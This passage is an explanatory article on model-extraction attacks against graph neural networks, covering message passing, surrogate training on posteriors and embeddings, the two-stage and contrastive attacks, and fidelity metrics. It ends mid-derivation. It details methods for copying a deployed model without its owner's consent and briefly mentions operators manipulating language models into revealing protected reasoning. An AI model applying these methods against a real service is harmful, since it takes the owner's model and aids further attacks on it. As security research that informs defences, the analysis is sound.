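# Stealing graph neural networks through their outputs: model extraction from posterior probabilities and embeddings

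## What a graph neural network service receives and returns

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships, papers by citations, or bank accounts by payments. Each node usually has features, a row of numbers that describes it. Cora, a citation graph used in a large share of this field's experiments, has 2,708 scientific papers as its nodes. Each paper's 1,433 features record which words from a fixed dictionary occur in it. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that computes an output for each node from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes. Its most common task is node classification, which on Cora means assigning each paper to one of seven classes.

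Owners of graph neural networks (GNNs) often keep the model on their own servers and let clients query it over the internet. In model extraction, an attacker copies the deployed model (the target) by collecting its answers and training a second model (the surrogate) to behave like it. How well this works depends on what a query contains and what the service returns, and both are more complicated for graphs than for images. An image classifier takes one picture and labels it, whereas a GNN's answer about one node also depends on other nodes, some of which the client may never have seen.

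### One round of message passing

Most GNNs work in rounds, one per layer, and in each round every node updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours. This is message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ as two steps:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \quad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

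Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. One simple variant in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) does both steps at once. It averages the node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

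For example, suppose three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, with features (4, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (2, 4) for C. The weight matrix leaves vectors unchanged, so only the averaging affects the result. Averaging A with its neighbour B gives (2, 1) for A. Averaging all three nodes gives (2, 2) for B, and averaging C with B gives (1, 3) for C.

After this round, A's vector contains information from B but not from C. In the second round, A's vector also gains information from C, because B's vector already includes it.

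| Node | Features | After one round | After two rounds | After two rounds, if C starts at (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| B | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.67, 2) | (3.33, 2) |
| C | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) | (4, 2.5) |

The last column repeats the calculation with a different C. A has no edge to C, but A's vector still changes from (2, 1.5) to (3, 1.5). In general, each prediction from a GNN with $l$ layers depends on the node's $l$-hop neighbourhood, meaning every node within $l$ steps of it. This neighbourhood can be large even when $l$ is 2. In *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, DeFazio and Ramesh (2019) note that people on a social network commonly have hundreds of friends, and they put the two-hop neighbourhood at roughly 10,000 users.

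Four architectures recur in the extraction literature, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate information from a node's neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), gives each neighbour a fixed weight that depends only on how many edges the node and that neighbour have. GraphSAGE, from Hamilton and colleagues, aggregates a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, which limits the computation needed for large neighbourhoods. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), learns to weight each neighbour using the features of both nodes. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu and colleagues, sums neighbours' features where others average them, so two identical neighbours give a different result from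 three.

### From features to a hard label

Suppose the three-node model stops passing messages after two rounds. Node A's embedding is then its vector at that point, (2, 1.5), and the layers that produced it are the encoder. The rest of the model is the head, a classifier that turns the embedding into one score per class. Suppose there are three classes, and the head uses the embedding's first number as the score for the first class, the second number for the second class, and the difference between them for the third. A's scores are then 2, 1.5 and 0.5.

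The softmax function converts scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum, 13.52, gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. This vector is the posterior. The hard label is only the class with the highest probability, here class 1, without the probability itself.

Each step from scores to posterior to hard label loses information. The posterior preserves the gaps between scores (the logarithm of 0.55/0.33 is about 0.5, the distance from 1.5 to 2) but not their level, since adding 10 to every score would leave the posterior unchanged. The hard label identifies only the highest-scoring class. If C starts at (8, 4), A's scores become 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and its posterior becomes roughly 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. A client who receives posteriors can detect this change two steps away from A,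 while one who receives only hard labels gets "class 1" both times.

Real models do not always separate encoder and head so neatly. The two-layer GCN of Kipf and Welling computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right)$$

where $X$ holds the features, $\hat{A}$ the edges in normalised form, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ the learned weights. The second $\hat{A}$ means that the final layer mixes neighbours once more while it computes the scores. Someone who holds the hidden-layer embeddings of this model still needs the edges to get from them to a class.

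### What the client sends and what comes back

A service can expose any of these quantities, and each has a legitimate use. A hard label is enough for sorting documents. A client who screens payments for fraud wants the posterior, to set a threshold for flagging them. Embeddings suit clients who want to train a small model for their own task on top of someone else's encoder. Hamilton and colleagues already envisioned providers supplying node representations to other applications as a service.

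Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, list further reasons to return embeddings, including fine-tuning pretrained GNNs and running models split between a local device and the cloud, which pass embeddings between the two parts. They also consider a service that returns only a pair of plotting coordinates for each node, computed with t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep similar ones close together. In their experiments, an embedding has 64, 128 or 256 numbers, a posterior has between three and eight, and a t-SNE point has two.

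Services also differ in the queries they accept. In Shen and colleagues' set-up, the client submits a node together with its $l$-hop subgraph, and so controls every feature and edge that the model will use. Other services hold the graph themselves. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Neptune Database now integrates with GraphStorm for scalable graph machine learning* (2025) announces one for the company's graph database, Neptune, in which a GNN endpoint fetches the neighbourhood from the database on demand and can return a node's class or a predicted link. An attacker cannot make up an input to a service like this. To get a new answer they have to change the stored graph, for instance by editing a profile or opening accounts, and DeFazio and Ramesh note that this takes more effort and looks more suspicious than sending an image classifier one more image.

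### Inductive and transductive use

Whether a service's model can take new inputs depends on whether it is transductive or inductive. A transductive model makes predictions only for the graph on which its owner trained it. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN on Cora with 20 labels per class, 140 in all, but gave it the features and edges of all 2,708 papers. It then predicted labels for the unlabelled papers in that graph. An inductive model learns a function that applies to nodes and graphs absent from training. Veličković and colleagues, for example, tested GAT on protein-interaction data with 20 graphs for training, two for validation and two for testing, and withheld the test graphs until the end.

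Whether a graph neural network is transductive or inductive depends more on how it is trained and used than on its architecture. For example, Hamilton and colleagues derived an inductive variant of GCN with only small changes to the formula.

Commercial services offer both transductive and inductive queries. Neptune ML, the machine-learning feature of the AWS database, answers a transductive query by looking up a prediction it computed at training time, according to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*. For an inductive query, it builds the relevant subgraph and runs the model at query time. Lookup is the default for clients who use the query language Gremlin, according to AWS's *Neptune ML predicates used in Gremlin inference queries*. Lookup is faster, and it also limits what an attacker can learn, because the service stores one prediction per node and editing a node's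 features does not change that prediction until the owner recomputes it.

The distinction matters for extraction because a transductive service can answer only about nodes in its own training graph. The attacker is therefore querying nodes whose features and edges, and in some cases true labels, were used to train the target. On the labelled nodes, the answer may reflect a label the target has fitted closely. High agreement with the target on the rest of the graph is weak evidence of agreement on any other graph.

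Shen and colleagues reject this setting as unrealistic because it requires the attacker's query graph to be part of the training graph. Their objection seems right for an outside customer of a prediction service, but less convincing for a member of the network. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who opens several accounts in a financial credit network and so knows their profiles and transactions. If the owner later trains on the whole network, the attacker has nodes in the training graph without having touched the training process.

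### Black-box extraction and its two goals

Nearly all of this research assumes black-box access. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes the standard version, in which the attacker can query the target but does not know its weights, architecture or training data. The attacker submits real or synthetic inputs, records the labels or probabilities returned, and trains a model on these input-output pairs.

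An attacker in a "black-box" experiment does not know the model but may still know a good deal about the data. Shen and colleagues assume that the query graph comes from the same distribution as the training graph, and in practice they take both from one dataset. The target model trains on 20% of the nodes, the attacker gets 30%, and the remaining 50% serve as the test set. The attacker also has the true classes of their nodes and uses them to train the surrogate's head. Extraction would be harder for an attacker who had none of this data.

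What the attacker wants from the copy differs from case to case. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, a study of ordinary neural networks, separate two goals, and the GNN literature has adopted their terms:

- Theft aims at a model as accurate as the target on the task itself. The thief wants the product without the cost of developing it, or wants to stop paying per query, and has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes.
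- Reconnaissance aims at a model that gives the same answers as the target, errors included. The copy is a rehearsal room for further attacks. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector: a faithful copy shows where the detector's boundaries lie, and a fraudster can search it for transactions that pass without sending the real service anything suspicious.

If the target makes mistakes, a surrogate can match its accuracy without matching all its predictions. Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 nodes correctly. A surrogate that also gets 90 right, but errs on ten different nodes, has the same accuracy but agrees with the target on only 80. This surrogate fully serves an attacker who wants to steal a working model, but it is mediocre for reconnaissance. Researchers therefore report both accuracy and fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the two models agree.

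Extraction works much like distillation, the common practice of training one model on the probability vectors that another produces. Someone who distils their own model can choose any training inputs and read any layer, whereas an extractor acts against the owner's wishes and is limited to what the interface allows. OpenAI calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who manipulated the company's language models into revealing protected reasoning.

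Extraction also does not recover the weights. Jagielski and colleagues show that queries alone cannot recover them exactly in a network with ReLU layers, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, doubling all the weights going into a hidden unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units. The same is true of the two-layer GCN above, which has a ReLU between $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. At best, queries can yield a functionally equivalent model, one that matches the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for small two-layer networks that do not use graphs. GNN attacks have a less demanding goal. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy performs like the target, even when its weights or architecture differ.

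### The first attacks on GNNs

DeFazio and Ramesh published the first attempt in December 2019 and called it preliminary. Their attacker controls one node's two-hop neighbourhood inside the target's own graph and knows in advance which features are typical of each class. The attacker repeatedly rewrites the features in this patch to imitate each class in turn, asks the target for its predictions, and trains a two-layer GCN on the collected versions. The attacker also connects every node in the patch to every other, because message passing brings nodes near the patch's boundary information from three and four hops out, which the attacker cannot see. With the extra edges, information from inside the patch outweighs it.

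On Cora, with ten versions per class, fidelity averaged 77% over ten patches that averaged 46 nodes, or 1.7% of the graph. With a hundred versions per class, the highest fidelity was 83%. DeFazio and Ramesh acknowledged that any provider who looked would find such edits highly suspicious.

In a paper first circulated in 2020, Wu and colleagues studied how the result depends on what the attacker knows. They defined seven attacks that differ in the attacker's knowledge of node features, edges, and a "shadow" graph from the same domain as the target's. When the attacker knew the features of some nodes in the training graph and the edges around them, the surrogate's predictions matched the target's on 85% to 90% of test nodes across the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer, and Pubmed.

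One of the seven attacks never queries the target. It trains a surrogate on a labelled shadow graph, and that surrogate still agreed with the target on 79% of test nodes in Cora. DeFazio and Ramesh had earlier reported 77% agreement. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of that 77% may be agreement that any two competent Cora classifiers would share.

Shen and colleagues extended model extraction to inductive models in 2021. Their attacker queries nodes outside the training set and receives posteriors, embeddings or t-SNE points. The attacker may or may not know the edges among the query nodes, so there are six scenarios. They described the earlier attacks as dependent on posteriors, but the attacker in the published version of Wu and colleagues' paper sees only labels.

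In all of these experiments, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on public research graphs and placed behind a simulated interface. *All Your GNN Models And Data Belong To Me*, a 2022 talk by Zhang, Shen and Benameur at the Black Hat security conference, covered the inductive attack, and its slides include a notice that every attack shown took place in a lab environment. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of setup in 2026, on ten public graphs. A simulated service has no query charges or security monitoring of its logs unless the experimenters add them.

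## How a surrogate is trained on posteriors or embeddings

The simplest way to extract a GNN is to query it for posteriors and train a second GNN on the same nodes until its outputs resemble those posteriors. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), which proposes a more elaborate attack, uses this "teacher-student" method as its most basic baseline.

The surrogate needs to be a GNN because the target's answer about a node depends on the node's neighbours. On Cora, Wu and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary neural network, matched the target's class on only 59% of test nodes. Their GCN surrogate, trained on the queried nodes and the graph around them, matched it on 90%. The attacker could not query some of the surrounding nodes, so it had no answers for them. These nodes still passed messages to the queried nodes during training, but the training loss excluded the surrogate's predictions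 for them.

### Matching posteriors

To train the surrogate, the attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the target's. DeFazio and Ramesh used cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\sum_{n}\sum_{c} f(n)_c \,\ln g(n)_c$$

Here $f(n)_c$ is the target's probability that node $n$ belongs to class $c$, and $g(n)_c$ is the surrogate's. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes the attacker as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, averaged over the queries. For one node it is

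$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(n)\,\|\,g(n)\big) = \sum_{c} f(n)_c \,\ln \frac{f(n)_c}{g(n)_c}$$

KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target's posterior. The surrogate does not affect that entropy, so training adjusts the weights in the same way under either loss. The practical advantage of KL divergence is that it falls to zero when the surrogate matches the target exactly.

Take node A from the three-node example, whose posterior was (0.55, 0.33, 0.12), and suppose that a half-trained surrogate outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Against the full posterior, the cross-entropy is

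$$-(0.55 \ln 0.6 + 0.33 \ln 0.2 + 0.12 \ln 0.2) = 1.005$$

Subtracting the posterior's entropy, 0.949, from the cross-entropy leaves a KL divergence of 0.056. If the service returns only the hard label, the attacker writes it as the vector (1, 0, 0), and the cross-entropy reduces to its first term, $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$.

| | Full posterior (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) | Hard label (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.005 | 0.511 |
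| KL divergence | 0.056 | 0.511 |
| Direction in which training moves the three class scores | (−0.05, +0.13, −0.08) | (+0.40, −0.20, −0.20) |

The last row matters more than the loss values, which are not comparable between columns. It shows the target vector minus the surrogate's output, which is the direction of a gradient step on the scores before the softmax. With the full posterior, training slightly lowers the score for class 1, where the surrogate is a little too confident, and raises the score for class 2. With the hard label, training raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2, the opposite of the changes needed to match the target model exactly. Even a surrogate that output exactly (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) would have a hard-label loss of 0.598, and further training would make it more confident than the target model.

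In preliminary experiments, DeFazio and Ramesh got higher fidelity when they replaced each posterior with its hard label. They had expected full posteriors to produce the better copy, and called the result unintuitive. A possible explanation is that fidelity measures only whether the two models' top classes match, and hard-label training concentrates on the top class. The experiments used two citation graphs and one architecture, so they don't settle whether hard labels generally work better. They also tried adding a second cross-entropy term for the true classes, but this did not improve fidelity.

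These plain losses are still used. In the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, one attack minimises KL divergence, another trains on hard labels, and a third trains two surrogates on hard labels with an extra loss that penalises differences between the surrogates. *ATOM* (2025), a paper on detecting extraction, defines the attacker's objective as minimising the difference in predictions, under any measure.

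The attacker can compute any loss only on the nodes they queried. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* therefore separates the attacker's training objective, minimising divergence on their own queries, from their ultimate goal, high accuracy on the owner's private task. A surrogate can have a low loss on the query graph and still do badly on nodes that look different.

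### The two-stage attack of Shen and colleagues

Neither formula works when the service returns embeddings, whose entries can be negative and need not sum to one. Shen and colleagues designed a single procedure that covers posteriors, embeddings and t-SNE points alike:

1. The attacker queries every node in the query graph and stacks the $n_Q$ responses as the rows of a matrix $R$.
2. They build an encoder, a two-layer GNN whose last layer is exactly as wide as one response, and train it for 200 passes over the query graph to reproduce $R$.
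3. They freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
4. They train a head on top of it for 300 passes. The head is a small two-layer network with 100 hidden units, which takes the encoder's output for a node and predicts the node's class.

The encoder and head together make up the surrogate. The loss for the encoder is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{n_Q}\,\big\|\hat{H}_Q - R\big\|_{2,1}$$

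where $\hat{H}_Q$ holds the encoder's outputs. The norm takes the Euclidean distance between the encoder's vector and the target's vector for each node, then adds up those distances. Shen and colleagues call this the RMSE (root mean square error) loss, although the formula as written is simply the average distance per node.

Suppose the attacker received the embeddings (2, 1.5) for node A and (1.67, 2) for node B. If the encoder outputs (2.3, 1.9) and (1.67, 1.9), the distances are 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss is their mean, 0.3. The same calculation works for posteriors. For the half-trained surrogate above, the distance between (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) is 0.16.

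The loss for the head is ordinary cross-entropy against the true classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{v}\sum_{i} c_{v,i}\,\ln O(\hat{h}_v)_i$$

Here $\hat{h}_v$ is the frozen encoder's output for node $v$, $O$ is the head, and $c_{v,i}$ is 1 if $i$ is the node's true class and 0 otherwise.

#### Why three kinds of response can share one loss

The encoder treats each response as a fixed-length row of numbers. Shen and colleagues argue that the distances between rows are informative. Nodes that are connected or close together in the graph should have similar embeddings and nearby t-SNE points, and nodes of the same class should have similar posteriors. An encoder that reproduces the rows also reproduces these distances, which a classifier can use to separate the groups of similar nodes.

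The argument is weakest for t-SNE. The target model computes embeddings and posteriors with a fixed function, which the surrogate can learn to approximate. t-SNE arranges a whole set of points at once without such a function, and a different run can place the same node elsewhere. The surrogate therefore learns to reproduce one particular layout of the query graph, which can still be useful if that layout separates the classes.

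#### Why embeddings do not reveal the class

An embedding gives a node's position in the target's embedding space, but the attacker never sees the target's head, which maps positions to classes. In the earlier example, the head used the first number of A's embedding (2, 1.5) as the score for class 1 and the second as the score for class 2, so it assigned A to class 1. A head that swapped the two scores would assign A to class 2, yet the service would return the same embedding. An attacker with only embeddings could perhaps find clusters of similar nodes, but could not tell which class each cluster corresponds to.

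Shen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the true classes of the query nodes, as in an earlier attack on image classifiers, and use them as labels to train the surrogate's classification head. The attacker needs some labels when the target returns embeddings or t-SNE points. With posteriors, the attacker could instead train the head on the class with the highest returned probability, but Shen and colleagues use the true classes there too.

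The assumption that the attacker holds labels for 30% of the nodes is strong, since the owner trains the target on 20%. An attacker with that much labelled data could train a decent GNN without querying the target. Comparing the surrogate with a GNN trained on those labels alone would show what the queries add.

Shen and colleagues compare the two-stage attack with the attack by Wu and colleagues that never queries the target. On Pubmed, the query-free attack had a fidelity of 82%, compared with 90% to 92% for the two-stage attack with posteriors. These figures come from different experiments, though. Wu and colleagues' target was a GCN with an accuracy of 81%, and their query-free surrogate came close to that, at 80%. Shen and colleagues' targets had accuracies between 90.5% and 92.4%.

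#### The experiments

Shen and colleagues used six public datasets. Three are citation networks (DBLP, Pubmed and Citeseer). The others link authors who interact (Coauthor), papers that share an author (ACM), and photography products that customers buy together (Amazon).

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Query nodes (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 17,716 | 105,734 | 1,639 | 4 | about 5,300 |
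| Pubmed | 19,717 | 88,648 | 500 | 3 | about 5,900 |
| Citeseer | 4,230 | 5,358 | 602 | 6 | about 1,300 |
| Coauthor | 34,493 | 495,924 | 8,415 | 5 | about 10,300 |
| ACM | 3,025 | 26,256 | 1,870 | 3 | about 900 |
| Amazon | 7,650 | 143,663 | 745 | 8 | about 2,300 |

The target and the surrogate are each a GIN, a GAT or a GraphSAGE model, which gives nine pairings. With three kinds of response, there are 27 attacks per dataset. Shen and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random splits.

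The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture. On Pubmed, a GraphSAGE surrogate trained on posteriors reached about 87% accuracy for each of the three target architectures, a loss of four or five points. The attack also works when the attacker does not know the edges between the query nodes and must first estimate them from the features.

### The contrastive attack of Podhajski and colleagues

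In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) kept the two stages but changed how the encoder learns. They reasoned that an attack should get as much as possible out of each answer, because queries cost money and risk detection, whereas the attacker can run their own surrogate as often as they like. In their view, the two-stage attack wastes information because it compares each node's two vectors in isolation and ignores how the target separates one node from another.

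They use a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for making a node's vector similar to the target's vector for the same node and different from the vectors of other nodes. A small extra layer $g$ first maps both kinds of vector into a shared space with 128 dimensions. Call the results $t_i$ for the target's response about node $i$ and $s_i$ for the surrogate's embedding of it. The loss over $n$ nodes is

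$$\mathcal{J} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i(t,s) + \ell_i(s,t)\big]$$

$$\ell_i(x,y) = \ln \frac{w(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{k} w(x_i, y_k) + \sum_{k \neq i} w(y_i, y_k)}, \qquad w(a,b) = \exp\!\left(\frac{c(a,b)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $c$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. In $\ell_i(t,s)$, the numerator measures how similar the two models' vectors for node $i$ are. The denominator sums the similarities between the target's vector for $i$ and the surrogate's vectors for every node, plus those between the surrogate's vector for $i$ and its own vectors for all the other nodes. The fraction grows when the encoder raises the similarity in the numerator and lowers the others. The term $\ell_i(s,t)$ is the same with the two models' roles swapped.

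The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and it controls how much weight small differences in similarity carry. Take a graph with only two nodes. Suppose the target's and the surrogate's vectors for node 1 have a similarity of 0.9, the target's vector for node 1 has a similarity of 0.2 with the surrogate's vector for node 2, and the surrogate's own two vectors have a similarity of 0.3. At a temperature of 1,

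$$-\ell_1(t,s) = -\ln\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.2} + e^{0.3}} = 0.72$$

At a temperature of 0.5 the loss falls to 0.44, and at 0.1 to 0.003. At a low temperature, this pair therefore adds little to the loss, and training concentrates on nodes that the encoder still confuses. Podhajski and colleagues set the temperature to 1. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so at this temperature every node in the graph contributes at least an eighth as much to the denominator as a perfect match would. The encoder therefore has to keep every node apart from all the others, including those of the same class, because the loss does not use class labels.

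The encoder still produces only vectors, so the attacker freezes it and trains a classification head on the true classes of the query nodes, as in the two-stage attack. Podhajski and colleagues call their attack unsupervised, which applies only to training the encoder.

#### Altering the graph without new queries

Podhajski and colleagues also alter the graph before they feed it to the surrogate. They choose these alterations, called augmentations, with the help of the graph's spectrum, which comes from the matrix

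$$\hat{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here $A$ records which nodes share an edge, and $D$ records how many edges each node has. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a value to every node, and its eigenvalue, between 0 and 2, is its frequency. For three nodes in a row, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. The eigenvector at 0 has the same sign on all three nodes, whereas the one at 2 changes sign across each edge. Low frequencies thus describe what neighbours have in common, and high frequencies how they differ.

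An altered graph $A'$ qualifies if it differs from the original more at high frequencies than at low ones:

$$|\phi_A(\lambda_m) - \phi_{A'}(\lambda_m)| > |\phi_A(\lambda_n) - \phi_{A'}(\lambda_n)| \quad \text{for } \lambda_m \in [1,2],\ \lambda_n \in [0,1]$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of each frequency in a graph. Podhajski and colleagues took this rule from earlier research on contrastive learning. Its effect is to change local detail while it preserves the broad structure, which is where the class information mostly lies if neighbours tend to share a class. The attacker then also masks features with a probability of 0.5 and drops edges with a probability of 0.1.

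The attacker queries the target once for each node in the original graph and stores the outputs. Training then needs no further queries. The attacker alters their own copy of the graph, runs the surrogate on it, and compares the surrogate's outputs with the stored ones. On Citeseer, the attacker can reuse about 1,300 stored outputs for 200 rounds of training on altered graphs.

Using these augmentations assumes that the target would have given nearly the same answer for the altered graph. This is often reasonable, since a good classifier should not depend on one edge or a few words, but it is not always true. In the three-node example, changing only C's features moved A's embedding from (2, 1.5) to (3, 1.5). When such changes do affect the target's output, the augmentations still train the surrogate to keep its own output nearly the same.

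### What the contrastive attack gained

Podhajski and colleagues corrected the data split before comparing the two attacks. They report that the code released by Shen and colleagues draws the test nodes from the whole dataset, so some of them had already been used to train or query the target. If the draw is uniform, this applies to about half of the test nodes. Podhajski and colleagues reran both attacks on separate sets of nodes. All 18 targets were 1 to 10 points less accurate than in the original paper, but the new targets also had smaller hidden layers, which may explain part of the drop.

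Fidelity changed less than accuracy. For GIN targets that return posteriors and GraphSAGE surrogates, the rerun two-stage attack was within about three points of its original fidelity on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, ACM, fidelity fell from 89% to 79%. The accuracies in Shen and colleagues' paper are therefore probably several points too high, but most of the fidelity figures look more robust.

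The table shows the rerun results for the same combination of models, with percentages for the two-stage attack and then for the contrastive one.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 77.2 | 73.5 → 78.1 | 79.9 → 83.4 |
| Pubmed | 84.4 | 84.6 → 85.9 | 91.4 → 89.6 |
| Citeseer | 83.4 | 76.2 → 81.4 | 79.4 → 84.3 |
| Coauthor | 91.2 | 90.1 → 94.2 | 91.8 → 95.7 |
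| ACM | 89.0 | 75.0 → 89.5 | 79.3 → 92.8 |
| Amazon | 81.9 | 84.2 → 88.1 | 80.1 → 81.6 |

These gains are clear, and on ACM they are large. But on five of the six datasets, the contrastive surrogate was more accurate than its target, by six points on Amazon. Imitation alone seldom produces this, so the extra accuracy more likely comes from the attacker's own labels, which outnumber the owner's. Since high accuracy in these experiments is partly due to the attacker's data, fidelity is a better measure of what the queries revealed.

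The contrastive attack's fidelity results are much less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims superior fidelity and accuracy "across all benchmarks", but the main text reports in detail only on GIN targets, with the GAT and GraphSAGE results in the appendix. For posteriors and embeddings with known edges, there are 36 comparisons per target architecture. With GIN targets, the contrastive attack had higher accuracy in all 36 and higher fidelity in 29. With GAT and GraphSAGE targets combined, it had higher accuracy in 39 of 72 and higher fidelity in only 7. Its fidelity results were better with t-SNE points, where it scored higher in 36 of 54 comparisons across all three architectures.

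Some of the losses in fidelity were considerable. When a GraphSAGE surrogate copied a GraphSAGE target on Pubmed from its embeddings, fidelity fell from 96.7% with the two-stage attack to 90.5% with the contrastive one, while accuracy rose slightly, from 85.3% to 85.8%. The augmentations may make the surrogate a more robust classifier but a less exact copy. This is only a guess, because the published comparisons do not separate the effect of the augmentations from that of the contrastive loss. The contrastive attack is usually at least as good for someone who wants a working model, but the older, simpler two-stage attack would have been the better choice for reconnaissance against a GAT or GraphSAGE target.

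The largest gain in the paper, 36.8 points of accuracy, mostly reflects the older two-stage attack's failure in one setting. In that setting, the attacker has to estimate the edges and trains a GraphSAGE surrogate on embeddings from a GIN target on Amazon. The two-stage attack reached only 52.5% accuracy there, while the contrastive attack reached 89.3%. With known edges, the two-stage attack reached 87.7% for the same pair of models, and the contrastive attack's lead was less than two points.

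Podhajski and colleagues also report that their attack needs fewer queries. On Citeseer, with a GIN target that returned posteriors or embeddings, it matched the best two-stage surrogate with half as many query nodes. This comparison again used GIN, the target architecture on which the contrastive attack performs best.

A year later, *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* used both methods as baselines, listing them among the state-of-the-art attacks and adapting them to models that classify whole graphs.

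## How closeness to the original is measured

An attack can raise a surrogate's accuracy and lower its fidelity, as the contrastive attack did on Pubmed, so a verdict on it depends on the measure. Take $n$ test nodes, and let $y_v$ be the true class of node $v$, $t_v$ the target's prediction and $s_v$ the surrogate's. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \mathbb{1}[s_v = y_v], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \mathbb{1}[s_v = t_v]$$

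where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both formulas grade the same predictions, but against different answer keys.

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity more broadly, as the probability that the two models give similar outputs on inputs from some chosen distribution. The usual choice is to compare top classes on ordinary test data, but this doesn't suit every attacker. An attacker who wants adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer, needs the models to agree on altered inputs. One who wants to learn whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) needs the surrogate to reproduce the target's confidence too.

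| Measure | What it compares | Attacker it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Surrogate's classes with the true classes | A thief who wants a working model |
| Macro F1 | The same, but with every class counted equally | A thief who needs the rare classes, such as fraud |
| Fidelity | Surrogate's classes with the target's | Someone preparing further attacks on the target |
| Divergence between posteriors | Surrogate's probabilities with the target's | Someone whose next attack relies on the target's confidence |

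### Rare classes and macro F1

The F1 score of a class combines two kinds of mistake: nodes wrongly put in the class (false positives, FP) and nodes wrongly left out of it (false negatives, FN). With TP as the number of nodes correctly put in the class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of this score over all classes, whatever their size.

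Suppose that 5 of 100 payments are fraudulent. The target flags five payments, four of them correctly. The surrogate labels every payment legitimate, so a fraudster could learn nothing from it about which payments get flagged. Its accuracy is still 95%, and so is its fidelity, since the two models differ only on the five flagged payments. Its F1 is 0.97 for legitimate payments and 0 for fraud, which gives a macro F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.89 for the target.

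Fidelity therefore has the same weakness as accuracy when classes are unequal. On Photo, a graph of photography products, one attack in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues produced surrogates with 95.5% accuracy and 96.8% fidelity but a macro F1 of only 62.0%. Macro F1 normally compares the surrogate's predictions with the true classes, but comparing them with the target's predictions instead would suit reconnaissance better.

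### The limits that accuracy sets on fidelity

The accuracies of the two models restrict how much they can agree. Call the target's accuracy $a_T$ and the surrogate's $a_S$. Let $w$ be the share of nodes that both models get wrong, and $q$ the share on which both give the same wrong class. The share that both get right is then $a_T + a_S - 1 + w$. The models agree on those nodes and on the share $q$, so

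$$\text{fidelity} = a_T + a_S - 1 + w + q$$

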